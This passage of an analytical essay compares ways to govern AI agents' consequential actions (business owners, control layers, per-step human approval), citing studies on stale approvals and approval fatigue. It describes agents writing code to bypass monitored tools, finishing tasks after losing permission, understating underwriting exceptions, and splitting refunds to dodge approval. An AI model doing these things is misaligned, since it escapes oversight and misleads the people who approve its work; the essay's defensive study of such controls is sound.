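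Microsoft has built a similar split into its identity system for agents. According to Microsoft's *Agent owners sponsors managers*, every agent needs at least one sponsor, a business representative who is accountable for the agent's purpose and decides whether to keep it. Technical administrators handle its configuration and credentials. (Microsoft calls these administrators "owners", but they are not the business owner.) Entra Diff, which tracks changes to the documentation, notes in *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) that a sponsor can disable an agent's identity but cannot enable it again or change its application settings. A claims manager acting as sponsor could therefore stop the claims agent before the $4,800 payment went out at 14:00, but would need someone else to restart it. The sound payments would wait until then.

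### Two proposals from consultancies

In *Designing Decision Rights for Agentic AI*, Subbarayalu, who works at the consultancy PwC, proposes more precise instructions for the owner to write. He describes an insurance AI agent that told a customer in writing that an annuity policy included an add-on it didn't have. A human reviewer discovered the error three weeks later. The agent had access to the product information, but nobody had decided what it could promise to a customer.

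Subbarayalu's solution is to attach authority to each action instead of giving the agent one general permission. The organisation lists the actions an agent may request and assesses each on six variables:

- how many records or systems it touches;
- whether anyone can undo it;
- its financial, legal or reputational impact;
- how sensitive the data are;
- whether it commits the organisation to something;
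- how quickly the organisation could recover from a mistake.

The result is one of five levels of authority. At the lowest level, the agent only recommends. At the second, it acts within limits that people have already approved. At the third, it acts and a person reviews the action immediately afterwards. At the fourth, it prepares the action and a named person approves it, and at the fifth, a person takes the final step. One agent can have all five levels for different actions. For example, reading a policy would be at the first level, and confirming in writing what it covers would be at the fourth.

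Subbarayalu proposes that every agent have a business owner and a technical owner. The organisation's leaders would decide which kinds of action to reserve for people, how much risk to accept at each level, and when to suspend an agent or reduce its authority. Subbarayalu argues that technical teams shouldn't make these judgements about risk alone.

This would have helped with the annuity, but the subscription renewal is harder. Subbarayalu typically puts vendor payments at the fourth level, so a named person would see the renewal before the agent paid for it. That person would also have to approve ordinary invoices, which are vendor payments too. If the company let the agent pay small amounts to known vendors without approval, the renewal could go unchecked again, unless renewals had their own category.

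The finance-folder plan could be missed for a different reason. Reading and summarising are at the first level, and a simple update is at the second. The plan would reach the fourth level only if someone had recorded that saving a file in that folder sends it outside the company.

McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* assigns responsibility for an agent's output to the people who use the agent in their workflow, who must make sure that the output serves their goals and follows the rules. It holds those who build, train or tune the agent accountable for its accuracy and safeguards. At an online retailer, for instance, a marketing manager might set a campaign's objectives and approve the text, while a marketing operations specialist adjusts the agent's targeting.

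However, McKinsey expects this division only where people lead the workflow and agents assist. Where agents lead or work independently, it expects the two kinds of accountability to merge. Plans in those workflows are the most likely to run before anyone has read them. A business manager given the merged role may not understand how the agent works, and an engineer may not know which payments make sense. The embedded finance leader at One New Zealand suggests that one person can sometimes cover both, but it may be hard to find such a person for every agent.

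Both proposals come from firms that sell advice on organising companies around AI, and neither includes evidence that its scheme stopped more bad plans. PwC also helps fund MIT CISR, so the apparent agreement between Subbarayalu and the MIT researchers is weaker support than agreement between unconnected sources would be.

### Thousands of actions and one manager

The main objection is that a senior manager can't see or judge thousands of live actions. SEEK favours human supervision but says the volume is too great for anyone to review every decision. A supervisor may also lack the expertise to evaluate every step, and people who work with capable agents tend to start deferring to them out of habit. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), practitioners report that organisations struggle to oversee every agent and its decisions.

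The UK's Mills Review found a related weakness in holding named managers accountable. According to TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, the Senior Managers Regime should keep working while AI assists people, but could come under pressure once people mainly approve or observe what AI does. A manager may then be accountable for decisions that are hard to understand and that change as the underlying model drifts.

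Supporters can reply that managers have never checked everything done in their name. A head of claims, for example, sets limits, appoints people to apply them and handles the cases those people escalate, without reviewing every payment. SEEK similarly describes an agent's supervisor as someone who sets its direction, watches for drift and intervenes when it departs from what the company intended. SEEK has built dashboards that show supervisors an agent's performance, costs and anomalies in real time.

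The Governance Institute of Australia suggests putting the limits in a statement of authority for each agent, which the board and executives approve. The statement covers the decisions the agent may make, its financial thresholds, when it must refer a case to someone, and the matters reserved for people. Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* reports that some financial firms in Singapore have already applied a similar framework, in which agents carry out routine payments within mandates set beforehand.

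This is a good answer to the problem of volume, but it only partly solves the problem of expertise, because a plan can cross several departments. In the finance-folder example, one manager answers for the analyst's work, another may run the project, and a third may decide who can see unpublished figures. Naming an owner for the agent doesn't give that person authority in all three areas. The owner can set conditions for their own process but needs the other managers to supply the rest.

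The comparison with staff is also imperfect, because an agent may carry on where a clerk would stop and ask. The owner's conditions therefore have to cover more situations than instructions to a clerk would.

### What remains of the owner's decision

Suppose the claims manager writes a condition requiring the agent to look up the latest estimate before every payment and hold the payment if the estimate exceeds $5,000. Software applies the condition at 14:00, finds the estimate of $7,200 and holds the $4,800 payment. The manager has effectively decided the case without seeing it. Even if the manager wrote the condition months ago, the decision reflects an estimate that arrived that morning, because the condition requires looking up the latest one.

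Now suppose the estimate hasn't changed, but at 11:30 a clerk receives a police report suggesting that the customer staged the loss. None of the manager's conditions covers police reports. Someone has to recognise that the report matters and hold the payment, and the clerk is much more likely to do this than the manager.

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) traces the distinction between formal authority (the right to decide) and real authority (effective control over the decision) to the economists Aghion and Tirole. The claims manager has formal authority over the payment. If the clerk can hold the payment, the clerk has real authority over it, but if the clerk can only message the manager, the payment may go out before the manager reads the message.

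*From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) uses the same distinction to ask whether workers can act on what an AI system produces or must send it to a supervisor. It also cites research suggesting that a manager might avoid delegating to AI, even when the AI is more accurate, because workers have less reason to exercise judgement if a machine makes the decisions. This is a problem for an owner who lets the agent handle every ordinary claim and expects a clerk to catch the strange ones, because the clerk may gradually lose the knowledge needed to recognise them.

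The owner also has to choose the right person. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) gives a constructed example of a company that configures an agent to screen discount requests using the official list of roles. The agent correctly blocks a new regional director, but it cannot recognise the role of the person colleagues rely on for these decisions, because that person has no formal authority in the system. A business owner who appoints a steward from the organisation chart could make the same mistake. If the person with the knowledge lacks business standing, the owner should grant it explicitly, with limits.

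The owner therefore still decides which conditions a plan must meet, which changes invalidate an approval, who may hold an action that the conditions don't cover, and whether that action waits or goes ahead if nobody answers. These decisions are important and require knowledge of the business, but the owner makes them before the plan runs. The steward, the clerk or the software then checks the plan as it runs. The view that the business owner should decide is most convincing as a claim about where the authority for the check comes from. It is much less convincing if the owner is supposed to do the checking personally, or if the company names an owner and gives nobody else the power to hold a payment.

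## The view that the team running the agents should decide, through a control layer

A business owner's conditions have no effect unless something applies them while the agent runs. Supporters of this view give that job to a control layer. They infer that the duty belongs to the operating team because its engineers build and maintain the layer. OpenAI likewise expects the teams that manage agents to be able to stop a single task, and preferably to have software that assesses the risk before anyone has to step in.

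### Why the software has to be outside the agent

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, argues that agents propose actions faster than people can approve, audit or review them. Fatmi, who works for a company that shares the system's name, measured how long a prototype control layer took to decide on an action. On one Apple computer with 256 rules loaded, half of the decisions took no more than 2.24 milliseconds and 95% took no more than 9.61. If an agent's actions take at least 100 milliseconds each, as Tallam estimates, a check this short adds little delay.

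Kaptein and colleagues explain why an agent can't reliably check itself. Instructions in its prompt make a breach less likely but can't prevent one. Checks built into the agent's program are stronger, but an agent that can write code might get around them, for instance by writing its own function for sending email instead of using the monitored email tool.

A control layer can also cover several agents. Suppose a bank keeps its advisers and traders apart so that confidential information about deals doesn't reach the traders. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal, then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, but together they may pass confidential information to the trading side. Each department's manager sees only one side of the exchange, while the operating team can see both, which is an advantage over a business owner who answers for a single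 process.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested whether agents would notice for themselves that they had lost permission to act. Five models worked through 18 tasks with a prompt that stated the authorisation rule. When the permission changed without a signal, all five mostly finished the task anyway, even when they had a tool that could have shown them the change. Timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorised effects for GPT, Fable and Sonnet, but fewer for the openly available models Qwen and Gemma.

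In a related set of programming tasks, agents fixed a bug, tested the fix and tried to publish it, but someone had withdrawn permission to publish to the live system. A publishing service that checked only whether the code had changed accepted all 12 unauthorised releases, while one that also checked the permission accepted none. After 11 of the 12 refusals, the agents continued the task by publishing to a test system instead, which their instructions allowed. The permission check added less than a millisecond on average.

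This is good evidence that software outside the agent should apply the check, but it isn't evidence that the engineers who run that software should decide what it checks for.

### From an approval to an allowance

The design by Bhadane and colleagues shows in detail how a control layer could catch a stale approval. Two of the four authors have RunCtrl email addresses. RunCtrl appears to be a business working on this kind of control, so they may have a commercial interest in it.

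The design starts with a register of consequential actions, which the paper calls a manifest. It lists every action that changes an official record or commits the company to an outside party, and records whether each one is reversible. For an insurer, running an internal clearance is reversible, but binding a policy, which commits it to provide cover, is not. An engineer owns the register, and the agent can't change it.

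The agent has no credentials for the systems on the register. A separate program, the action connector, holds them and must get the controller's permission before carrying out a registered action. If the agent could also reach the payment system through an old administrative account, the controller could not stop a payment made through that account.

Everything relevant to a case goes into an append-only log. Software can add entries to the log but can't change or remove them. Each entry is labelled according to its source. An inspector's finding is labelled a fact, an agent's summary an assertion, and an automated evaluator's score a signal. The labels stop an agent's summary from quietly replacing the findings it summarises, but they don't guarantee that a fact is true, since the software that reads documents can misread a number.

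When the agent proposes an action, the controller rebuilds the case from the log, applies the rules, and records the value and version of every input it used. For a claim payment, these inputs would include the loss estimate, the payment limit, the approver's authority and the version of the policy in force. The controller doesn't use a language model at this stage, so the same inputs always produce the same decision, and an auditor can reproduce it later.

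The design then distinguishes approvals from allowances, which people often confuse. An approval is a recorded decision by a person or an authorised agent. An allowance is the controller's permission to carry out a particular action, and it lasts only while the recorded inputs stay the same. If last week's facts have changed, the allowance lapses, but a manager's approval can remain on file as a good decision about those facts. Wu and colleagues similarly distinguish a decision from a single-use grant, which software checks again when the agent tries to use it.

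If a new event changes one of the inputs, the controller cancels the allowance and decides again. With the $4,800 claim, the revised estimate would cancel the allowance, but a change to the customer's phone number would not. The cancellation is permanent. If the estimate rose to $7,200 and fell back to $4,800, the controller would still need to make a new decision, because the log records the change.

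Just before acting, the connector checks whether the allowance is still current. The software has to handle this check and the action as one unit, with no new event entering the log between them. Otherwise an estimate could arrive after the check but before the payment.

The controller can reach seven outcomes:

- **Allow:** the action goes ahead.
- **Monitor:** the action goes ahead under observation, if someone can undo it or make up for it.
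- **Require evidence:** the action waits for named facts, such as a signed statement of a property's value.
- **Escalate:** the case goes to a reviewer.
- **Pause:** the action waits until someone settles a question, such as which version of a rule applies.
- **Deny:** the controller refuses an action that nobody in the company may take.
- **Roll back:** recovery begins for an effect that has already landed.

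If several rules cover a proposed action, the most restrictive outcome applies. Rolling back isn't ranked among these outcomes because undoing a payment isn't a stricter way of refusing it.

### Submission 8871 from t0 to t5

The application to insure commercial property worth $8.2 million shows what the allowance adds. Bhadane and colleagues call it submission 8871 and follow it through six steps:

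| Step | Event | What the controller records | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| t0 | Software finds three exceptions to the underwriting guidelines | Three facts, each with its source | Later checks can use all three |
| t1 | The agent reports "one material issue" and recommends binding the policy | The summary, as an assertion alongside the facts | The mismatch can trigger monitoring or a referral |
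| t2 | A junior underwriter approves | The approver, the policy version and the state of the case | The approver lacks standing, so the case goes to a senior underwriter |
| t3 | A senior underwriter reviews all three exceptions, resolves the faulty summary and approves | A valid approval of a case with three exceptions | The controller can issue an allowance |
| t4 | An inspector reports a fourth exception | A new fact that changes an input to the decision | The allowance lapses |
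| t5 | The agent tries to bind the policy | Four exceptions and an approval that covered three | The controller withholds the policy and decides again |

At t5, a simpler guard that looked for a valid request and a senior approval would find both. Checking the property's value again wouldn't help, because it is still $8.2 million. Software can detect the problem only by comparing the case the senior underwriter approved with the current case. The $4,800 claim is easier to check, because looking at the latest estimate would be enough.

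The controller can't determine whether the fourth exception is a minor problem, like a loose handrail, or a serious one, like a sprinkler system that doesn't work. It can only hold the policy until someone with the right authority has reviewed the exception. Someone in underwriting also had to tell the engineers that a property of this value needs a senior underwriter and that the agent may not merge three exceptions into one.

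### The 42-case replay

Bhadane and colleagues tested the design with 42 cases they wrote, each a scripted series of events with a stated correct outcome. The cases included 27 with failures and 15 without. They ran the cases, with no live agent, through their controller and through a simpler version that decides only once, when the agent proposes an action.

In 15 cases, a later event invalidated an approval. The simpler version detected none of these, while the full controller detected all 15. It held 14 of the actions before they took effect and arranged compensation for the other, which had already taken effect. That action was valid when it left the controller, but the facts changed before the outside system finished carrying it out, so no check at the company's end could have prevented this.

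The comparison limits what these numbers show. Software that never checks again will miss later changes, and the paper says this choice of comparator was deliberate. It also acknowledges that software applying current rules just before each action could catch many of the same changes, but it reports no test against such software. The same people wrote the rules, the cases and the correct answers. The replay therefore shows that the controller follows its specification, but not how much it would improve on a well-built alternative or how often it would help in a real company.

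The replay also suggests that the extra safety might require more human decisions, since referrals to a person rose from 5 to 14 of the 43 proposed actions. One clean case needed a second decision only because an amount had changed, even though it stayed within the same limit. An operating team would probably face pressure to cut such referrals, and it would need reviewers' help to know which ones were unnecessary.

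That depends largely on choosing which changes matter. In a separate test, 10 to 20 irrelevant events followed each allowance. A version that treated any change to the case as relevant made 74 repeat decisions and cancelled five allowances needlessly, while a version that monitored only selected inputs did neither. But the authors had selected those inputs themselves, in cases they had written. In a real claims department, an engineer may not know that an input matters, and leaving it out would let a stale approval through.

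### Judging the plan before any step runs

The controller in this design acts when the agent proposes a registered action, by which time the agent may already have taken several steps. Tallam, of the company Kamiwaza AI, proposes an architecture that can judge the whole plan before any of it runs.

A decision component at the centre of the control layer receives the plan, the chain of people and agents behind it, and a record of what the agent has done so far. It sends instructions to four sets of controls that most large companies already have, for networks, identities, data, and the machines agents run on. These controls carry out its decisions and no longer make their own. Tallam's reason is that four separate checks can each approve an action on partial information, even though the action as a whole exceeds the agent's authority.

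Software can intervene at seven points in an agent's work. In the case of the confidential report saved to a shared project folder, it could do the following:

1. **When the agent forms a plan**, notice that confidential figures would end up in a folder that outsiders can read.
2. **When it retrieves information**, restrict it to the one report it needs.
3. **When it selects a tool**, limit the tool to internal folders.
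4. **When it fills in the details**, change the destination.
5. **When it commits the action**, hold the file for approval.
6. **When it receives the result**, begin to reverse the action if the response shows that outsiders have access.
7. **When the software seals the record**, confirm that the record shows who acted, on whose authority and with what effect.

The earliest point is the most useful because nothing has happened yet, but few of the systems that run agents give outside software access to the plan. All of them allow a check when the agent commits an action. This check comes late but can still block the file if the software has recorded that the agent read something confidential. Tallam suggests that companies start with this check and add earlier ones as their systems allow.

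The architecture also makes authority shrink as one agent delegates to another. If K₀ is the set of permissions that the original person held when delegating, and K₁ to Kₙ are the sets held by each agent down the chain, the last agent can use only:

K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

An agent can use only the permissions that everyone in the delegation chain has. Suppose a manager who may read and pay invoices gives the task to a planning agent, which passes only the reading to a second agent. The second agent can't pay anything, even if its own account would normally allow it. Each permission also has an expiry time, which an agent can shorten when it delegates but never extend.

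Tallam applies the same thinking to approvals. A support agent that needs approval for a large refund might reach the same result by giving the customer several small credits or a free upgrade. Tallam would require approval for giving away value, whichever tool the agent uses. Taken literally, this would also send every small refund to a person. To keep small refunds automatic, the software would have to track the total given to each customer, and somebody would have to choose the limit and the period it covers.

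The measured results cover only the core of the system. It calculated the final permissions correctly in all 5,000 randomly generated delegation chains and rejected all 5,000 attempts to add authority along the way. Decisions took about 5 to 15 microseconds on average. In a test of the audit log, a basic chain of linked records revealed only 88.2% of deletions, because nothing linked back to the last record. Periodically confirming the latest record raised this to 100%.

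The test used simulated agents and simulated company controls. It shows that the calculations are right and fast enough, but not that the architecture would stop bad plans in a working business. Tallam calls for a full test as the next step. Tallam also wants a standard way for agents to expose their plans. Tallam mentions a Cloud Security Alliance working group as a place to develop it, and discloses being a member.

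Under this architecture, the network, identity and data teams would keep running their controls, but whoever ran the central component would decide what those controls enforced. An attacker who took over that component would also control every decision. Tallam wants a policy language that security teams can write in, so either they or the engineers who run the agents could own the component.

### What the commercial approaches give up

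Companies that buy a control layer face similar trade-offs. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* compares six approaches that vendors take:

| Approach | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed process | People map the process in advance, with its approvals and deadlines, and the agent works inside it | Limits that adapt, because people set them at design time |
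| Planning by the platform | The vendor's software plans each task and gives approved steps to the agent | The agent's own planning, which may be why the company bought it |
| Plan interception | Software checks the agent's plan, or its riskiest steps, before they run | Some freedom to replan, because the check holds only while the plan stays stable |
| Credential and connector checks | Software approves, holds or blocks the use of each tool | Influence over the agent's reasoning, and protection from harm that doesn't depend on a blockable tool |
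| Identity limits | Each agent has its own identity, a human sponsor and a defined role | Control over what the agent does with access it properly has |
| Drift detection | Software watches a running agent and can stop it if its behaviour departs from the usual pattern | A check before the work starts |

Different approaches would catch different failures. A fixed process would have stopped the invoice agent from renewing the document-signing subscription because the process had no renewal step. Drift detection might have missed the renewal, since paying a known vendor is ordinary behaviour for an invoice agent. In the finance-folder case, checking the plan could work well, but identity limits would do little because the analyst's agent had every permission it used.

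Forrester concludes that no vendor governs agents from end to end, and advises companies to combine credential controls with checks on plans or behaviour where they can. It also warns that the choice of controls limits which agents a company can safely use. A company that relies on checking plans, for example, will struggle to control an agent that keeps changing its plan. The choice therefore determines which work the business can automate, even if the operating team regards it as a technical one.

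Agents bought from another company are harder to control because they may reveal neither their plans nor their individual actions. The buyer may get only a description of what the agent can do and the seller's claims about how it behaves. In that case, plan interception is impossible, and the buyer can't independently verify that the agent follows its rules. Forrester suggests that sellers might have an incentive to reveal their agents' plans if control platforms gave agents that hide them a lower trust rating and restricted those agents accordingly.

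Until then, the controller that Bhadane and colleagues describe has the advantage of not needing to see the plan. It can hold a payment from an opaque agent if the payment goes through the buyer's own connector. If the agent approves and pays a claim entirely within the seller's platform, the buyer's engineers have nowhere to put the controller.

### Dividing the duties with an outside provider

How much the operating team can control depends on who runs the software around the model. OpenAI distinguishes agents that a company manages itself from agents that a provider manages on its own platform.

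If the company manages the agent, it also manages the machines, credentials and access controls, while the provider runs the model and processes the data the company sends. The company's engineers can put a control layer wherever they like. If the provider runs the platform, it is usually responsible for securing the service and keeping customers' data separate. The company still decides who may use the agent, what data the agent may access, what authority it has and when it needs approval.

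The provider and the company share responsibility for credentials. A provider that stores them must protect them and enforce the limits on the access they give. The company must set those limits narrowly and confirm that they work. The company also remains responsible for any connector it runs, even when the request comes from an agent on the provider's platform.

OpenAI also advises companies to put each limit as close as possible to the effect it is meant to control. For example, a payment limit belongs in the payment system and a rule about software releases in the release system. This helps a company keep control over an agent that someone else runs, but it also spreads the plan check across systems with different owners. The payment system's administrators can enforce a limit without knowing the rest of the agent's plan.

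Updates are a particular risk because a provider's update may let a previously read-only connector change records. OpenAI recommends blocking the new action until the connector's owner has reviewed it. Without such a rule, an update could leave a register of consequential actions incomplete even if the engineer who maintains it made no mistake.

OpenAI holds the person or organisation that deployed an agent responsible for the outcome, regardless of who runs the platform. This position suits OpenAI because it sells agents, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also gives operational responsibility to the organisation that configures an agent, sets its policies and issues its credentials. Neither source specifies which people in that organisation should take on the responsibility.

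### Who writes the conditions

Bhadane and colleagues assign the register to an engineer but don't say who writes the business rules that the controller applies. The register also contains business judgements. For example, if the engineer labels claim payments as compensable instead of irreversible, the controller will be more lenient with doubtful ones. The claims department should judge whether an insurer can realistically recover money from a customer.

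Kaptein and colleagues describe a control layer that estimates how likely an agent's next step is to break a rule, given everything the agent has done so far. The company tries to complete as many tasks as possible while keeping the expected cost of violations within an acceptable limit. Engineers can build the estimate, but whoever is responsible for the payments should choose the limit, because that means deciding how many late payments to accept to avoid one wrong payment.

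The facts needed for the check also come from different sources. In Santos-Grueiro's account, the user or a policy service supplies the permission, the owner of the affected record supplies its current version, and the software that coordinates the agents can confirm that earlier steps have finished. The service that makes the change performs the final check.

Combining these facts correctly should be the operating team's job, and it is easy to get wrong. Suppose one approval covers version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket changes to version 8, and someone approves that version, then withdraws the approval. The older approval is still active. If the software checks separately whether any approval is active and whether any approval matches the current version, both checks pass, even though no active approval covers version 8. Everyone supplied accurate information, but the engineers' software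 combined it incorrectly. Santos-Grueiro's remedy is to require a single complete approval that passes every test.

Wu and colleagues' scheme could help divide the work of writing policy. It has a root policy and an operational policy, which can add requirements but never weaken the root policy. They don't assign these to departments, but a claims manager and a compliance officer could write the root policy together. Engineers could then add a rule that holds all payments when the feed of loss estimates is down, but they could not raise the payment limit to clear a backlog.

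Writing the root policy may be the hardest part. Tallam observes that many companies' protections exist only as habits and conventions, and that companies consistently underestimate the work of turning them into explicit rules. For example, an experienced claims clerk might always call a customer whose bank details changed the day before a payment, but the engineers won't know to include that check if nobody has written it down.

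### When nobody wrote the condition

A control layer can refuse anything that its rules don't explicitly permit, as Fatmi's does. This helps when an agent attempts an entirely new kind of action, but not when a general rule permits the action and nobody has written the exception that should block it. Bhadane and colleagues write that "an unencoded rule is unenforceable." For example, a rule that allows claim payments below $5,000 also allows the payment to the customer who may have staged the loss, unless someone has written a rule about police reports.

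Responsibility for such a payment depends on why the controller didn't stop it. If the claims manager had asked for a rule about police reports and an engineer left it out, the operating team is at fault. The team is also at fault if the rule existed but the report never reached the log, or if the payment went through a route that the controller didn't cover. If the manager never mentioned police reports, an engineer could hardly be expected to think of them.

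In practice, the cause may be less clear. The engineer may have asked which events should stop a payment, and the manager may have given a quick list from memory. A company can reduce this problem by having the manager approve the list of inputs for each decision and the engineer show what happens when each input changes. The company would then know who had agreed to the list, but someone would still have to notice when it needed a new entry.

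Better engineering would not remove every limit of a control layer. Fatmi deliberately doesn't address whether an action is what the user wanted. Wu and colleagues don't claim to establish that the evidence is true or the outcome correct. Santos-Grueiro's guarantee doesn't cover facts that the policy omits or the choice between two authorised actions. Tallam acknowledges that an agent that makes poor decisions within its authority will keep making them.

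The controller for submission 8871 has the same limitation. It can determine whether the required facts are present, where they came from and whether the agent's summary agrees with them, but not whether the insurer should cover the building. Bhadane and colleagues leave that decision to a person, and they accept that the person may decide badly even with an accurate record.

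## The view that a person should approve each consequential step

Supporters of human approval generalise from cases like submission 8871, where a person must decide whether the insurer should cover the building. They argue that some judgements can't be written as rules in advance, so an agent should wait for approval from a person with business standing before taking any step that is serious or hard to undo.

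A person who approves each consequential step just before it takes effect can react to facts that conditions written in advance don't cover, such as the police report about the staged loss. The approver may also have a suspicion that is hard to put into a rule, for instance that three repair invoices from different builders look oddly alike.

The approver could come from any department. For submission 8871 it would be a senior underwriter, and for the document-signing subscription, whoever is authorized to sign contracts. Approval works only if that person notices when something is wrong.

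### Checkpoints in Singapore's framework

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Version 1.5, published on 20 May, accepts that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale. It advises organisations to require approval at checkpoints of four kinds:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law;
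- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending a message or making a payment;
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- actions that cross a limit the user has set, such as a purchase above a certain amount.

A person would have to approve the subscription renewal because it is a payment, but they would also have to approve every ordinary invoice. The finance-folder plan might go ahead without approval, because saving a file is easy to reverse and the agent saves files in that folder every day. The plan would count as high-stakes only if the software recognised that this file would disclose confidential figures.

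IMDA also says a request for approval should be short and make the risk clear, rather than present the approver with long logs. A yes or no is enough for a routine action, but a person reviewing a plan may need to edit it, and a high-risk decision may call for a written justification. If no approver is available, or the agent attempts something that no approval policy covers, the software should refuse the action.

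The framework suggests how to divide the wider duties:

| Group | Duties |
|---|---|
| Decision makers, such as board members and department heads | Set the goals for using agents, the permitted uses, the limits on data access and the process for escalating problems |
| Product teams | Design, build and test the agents, monitor them after release and teach people to use them |
| Cybersecurity teams | Set baseline protections and probe the agents for weaknesses |
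| Users | Use the agents responsibly, attend training, follow the policies and report faults |

None of these lists includes approving an agent's actions at a checkpoint. IMDA offers the division only as an illustration, so a company could give this duty to any group, but it would have to choose to do so. In one of the framework's case studies, PwC Singapore gives the duty to users. Its agents draft sections of internal reports, and subject specialists check and approve each draft before anyone relies on it. Approving a draft is easier than approving a payment, because a draft has no effect while it awaits approval.

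IMDA advises organisations to check whether approvals work by tracking how often people reject or change what an agent proposes and how long they take to respond. A low rejection rate may mean approvers are accepting everything automatically, and a short response time may mean they are tired or trust the agent too much. Organisations can also look for approvers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

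These measures are easy to collect but ambiguous. An approver who rejects 1% of requests might be careless, or the agent might be right 99% of the time. To tell the difference, the organisation has to know which requests deserved rejection.

### What EU law requires of the overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for faults, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

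This power to intervene is different from a duty to approve every step. Article 14 requires approval of individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The junior underwriter who approved submission 8871 had access to the system but probably lacked the necessary authority. The organisation must also monitor the system and suspend it if there is reason to think that using it as instructed creates certain serious risks. Otherwise, Article 26 leaves the organisation free to arrange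 oversight as it likes, including which department provides the overseers.

IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that teams often point to an organisation chart and assume it satisfies Article 26. A chart can show that someone is senior, but not that they understand the agent's output or can stop a payment.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Many companies' agents will fall outside the rules because classification depends on what a system does. IAPP contrasts a chatbot that answers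 employees' general questions with systems that rank job applicants, route insurance claims or assess creditworthiness.

An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warns against treating oversight as a cure-all, because people don't always judge AI decisions well. Several experiments have measured how well people judge agents' plans and actions.

### Whether people notice a flawed plan

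*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people judge an agent better when they take part in its work. The analysis covers 248 online participants, who each completed six everyday tasks with an agent in a simulated environment. The agent wrote a plan, then turned each step into an action. The researchers divided the participants into four groups of about 60. One group could edit the plan, another could approve or correct each action, a third could do both, and the last could do neither.

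Three of the agent's original plans were sound and three were flawed. One task was to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 US dollars. The agent put both transactions into a single step, but it could carry out only one action per step, so it missed one of them.

Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result. In the two groups that couldn't edit plans, between 79% and 97% of participants trusted each flawed plan. Letting participants edit plans didn't improve their judgement overall. In all four groups, trust matched the quality of the plan about half the time, roughly as often as if someone had trusted all six original plans.

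Nor did involvement reliably improve the results. The table shows the average share of tasks that ended correctly:

| | Agent acts alone | Person approves or corrects each action |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's plan stays as written | 54% | 53% |
| Person can edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

None of these overall differences was statistically significant, but some tasks showed clear effects. Nobody completed the currency task without editing the plan, while 10% to 13% of those who could edit it succeeded. In the alarm task, where the original plan was correct, editing lowered the success rate from 89–95% to 75–82%.

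Approving each action helped most with planning a trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people approved each action and could correct it, the success rate rose from 3–6% to 22–23%, though more than three-quarters of attempts still failed. The improvement supports checking during execution, because inspecting the plan would not have revealed the wrong choice.

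The study is a limited guide to business approvals. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much older model, and the participants were online workers doing invented tasks. The currency plan failed partly because of the agent's one-action rule, which was new to the participants, although the tutorial explained it. A senior underwriter would know far more about an insurance application than the participants knew about their tasks. However, while a better agent makes fewer mistakes, the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

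A second set of experiments involved people who knew the technology well. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that operates a web browser. In the first experiment, 12 employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once and could read a record of the agent's steps. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes and 10 of 12 attempts to calculate the saving from annual aquarium passes. One participant believed from the log that the agent had put three items in the shopping cart, but the cart contained only two.

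The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test, another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than people using the older display that the agent was right. Those who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. With so few participants, the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the result is a warning against judging an approval screen by how much reviewers like it.

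### Approving out of habit

Approval becomes less reliable over time. People may trust a system too much because it is usually right, which is called automation bias, or become less attentive after many requests, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue in users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, who click "approve" so often that they stop looking closely at what they are approving.

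Fatigue and automation bias need different remedies. Sending people fewer requests should reduce fatigue, but not necessarily automation bias, which may get worse as agents improve. If one payment in a thousand is wrong, someone who approves every payment without reading it will be right 999 times and have little reason to start reading.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to carry out individual actions. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. However, 62% of users have at some point turned off either all requests or those for shell commands (text instructions to the computer), and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off.

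Anthropic tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on programming tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. At some point in each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

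Anthropic's automated check, which reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. The company has a commercial interest in this result, because agents that don't wait for approval can do more work. The testers also had none of their own code at risk. Still, the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, and a claims payment based on an outdated estimate would be much harder to spot.

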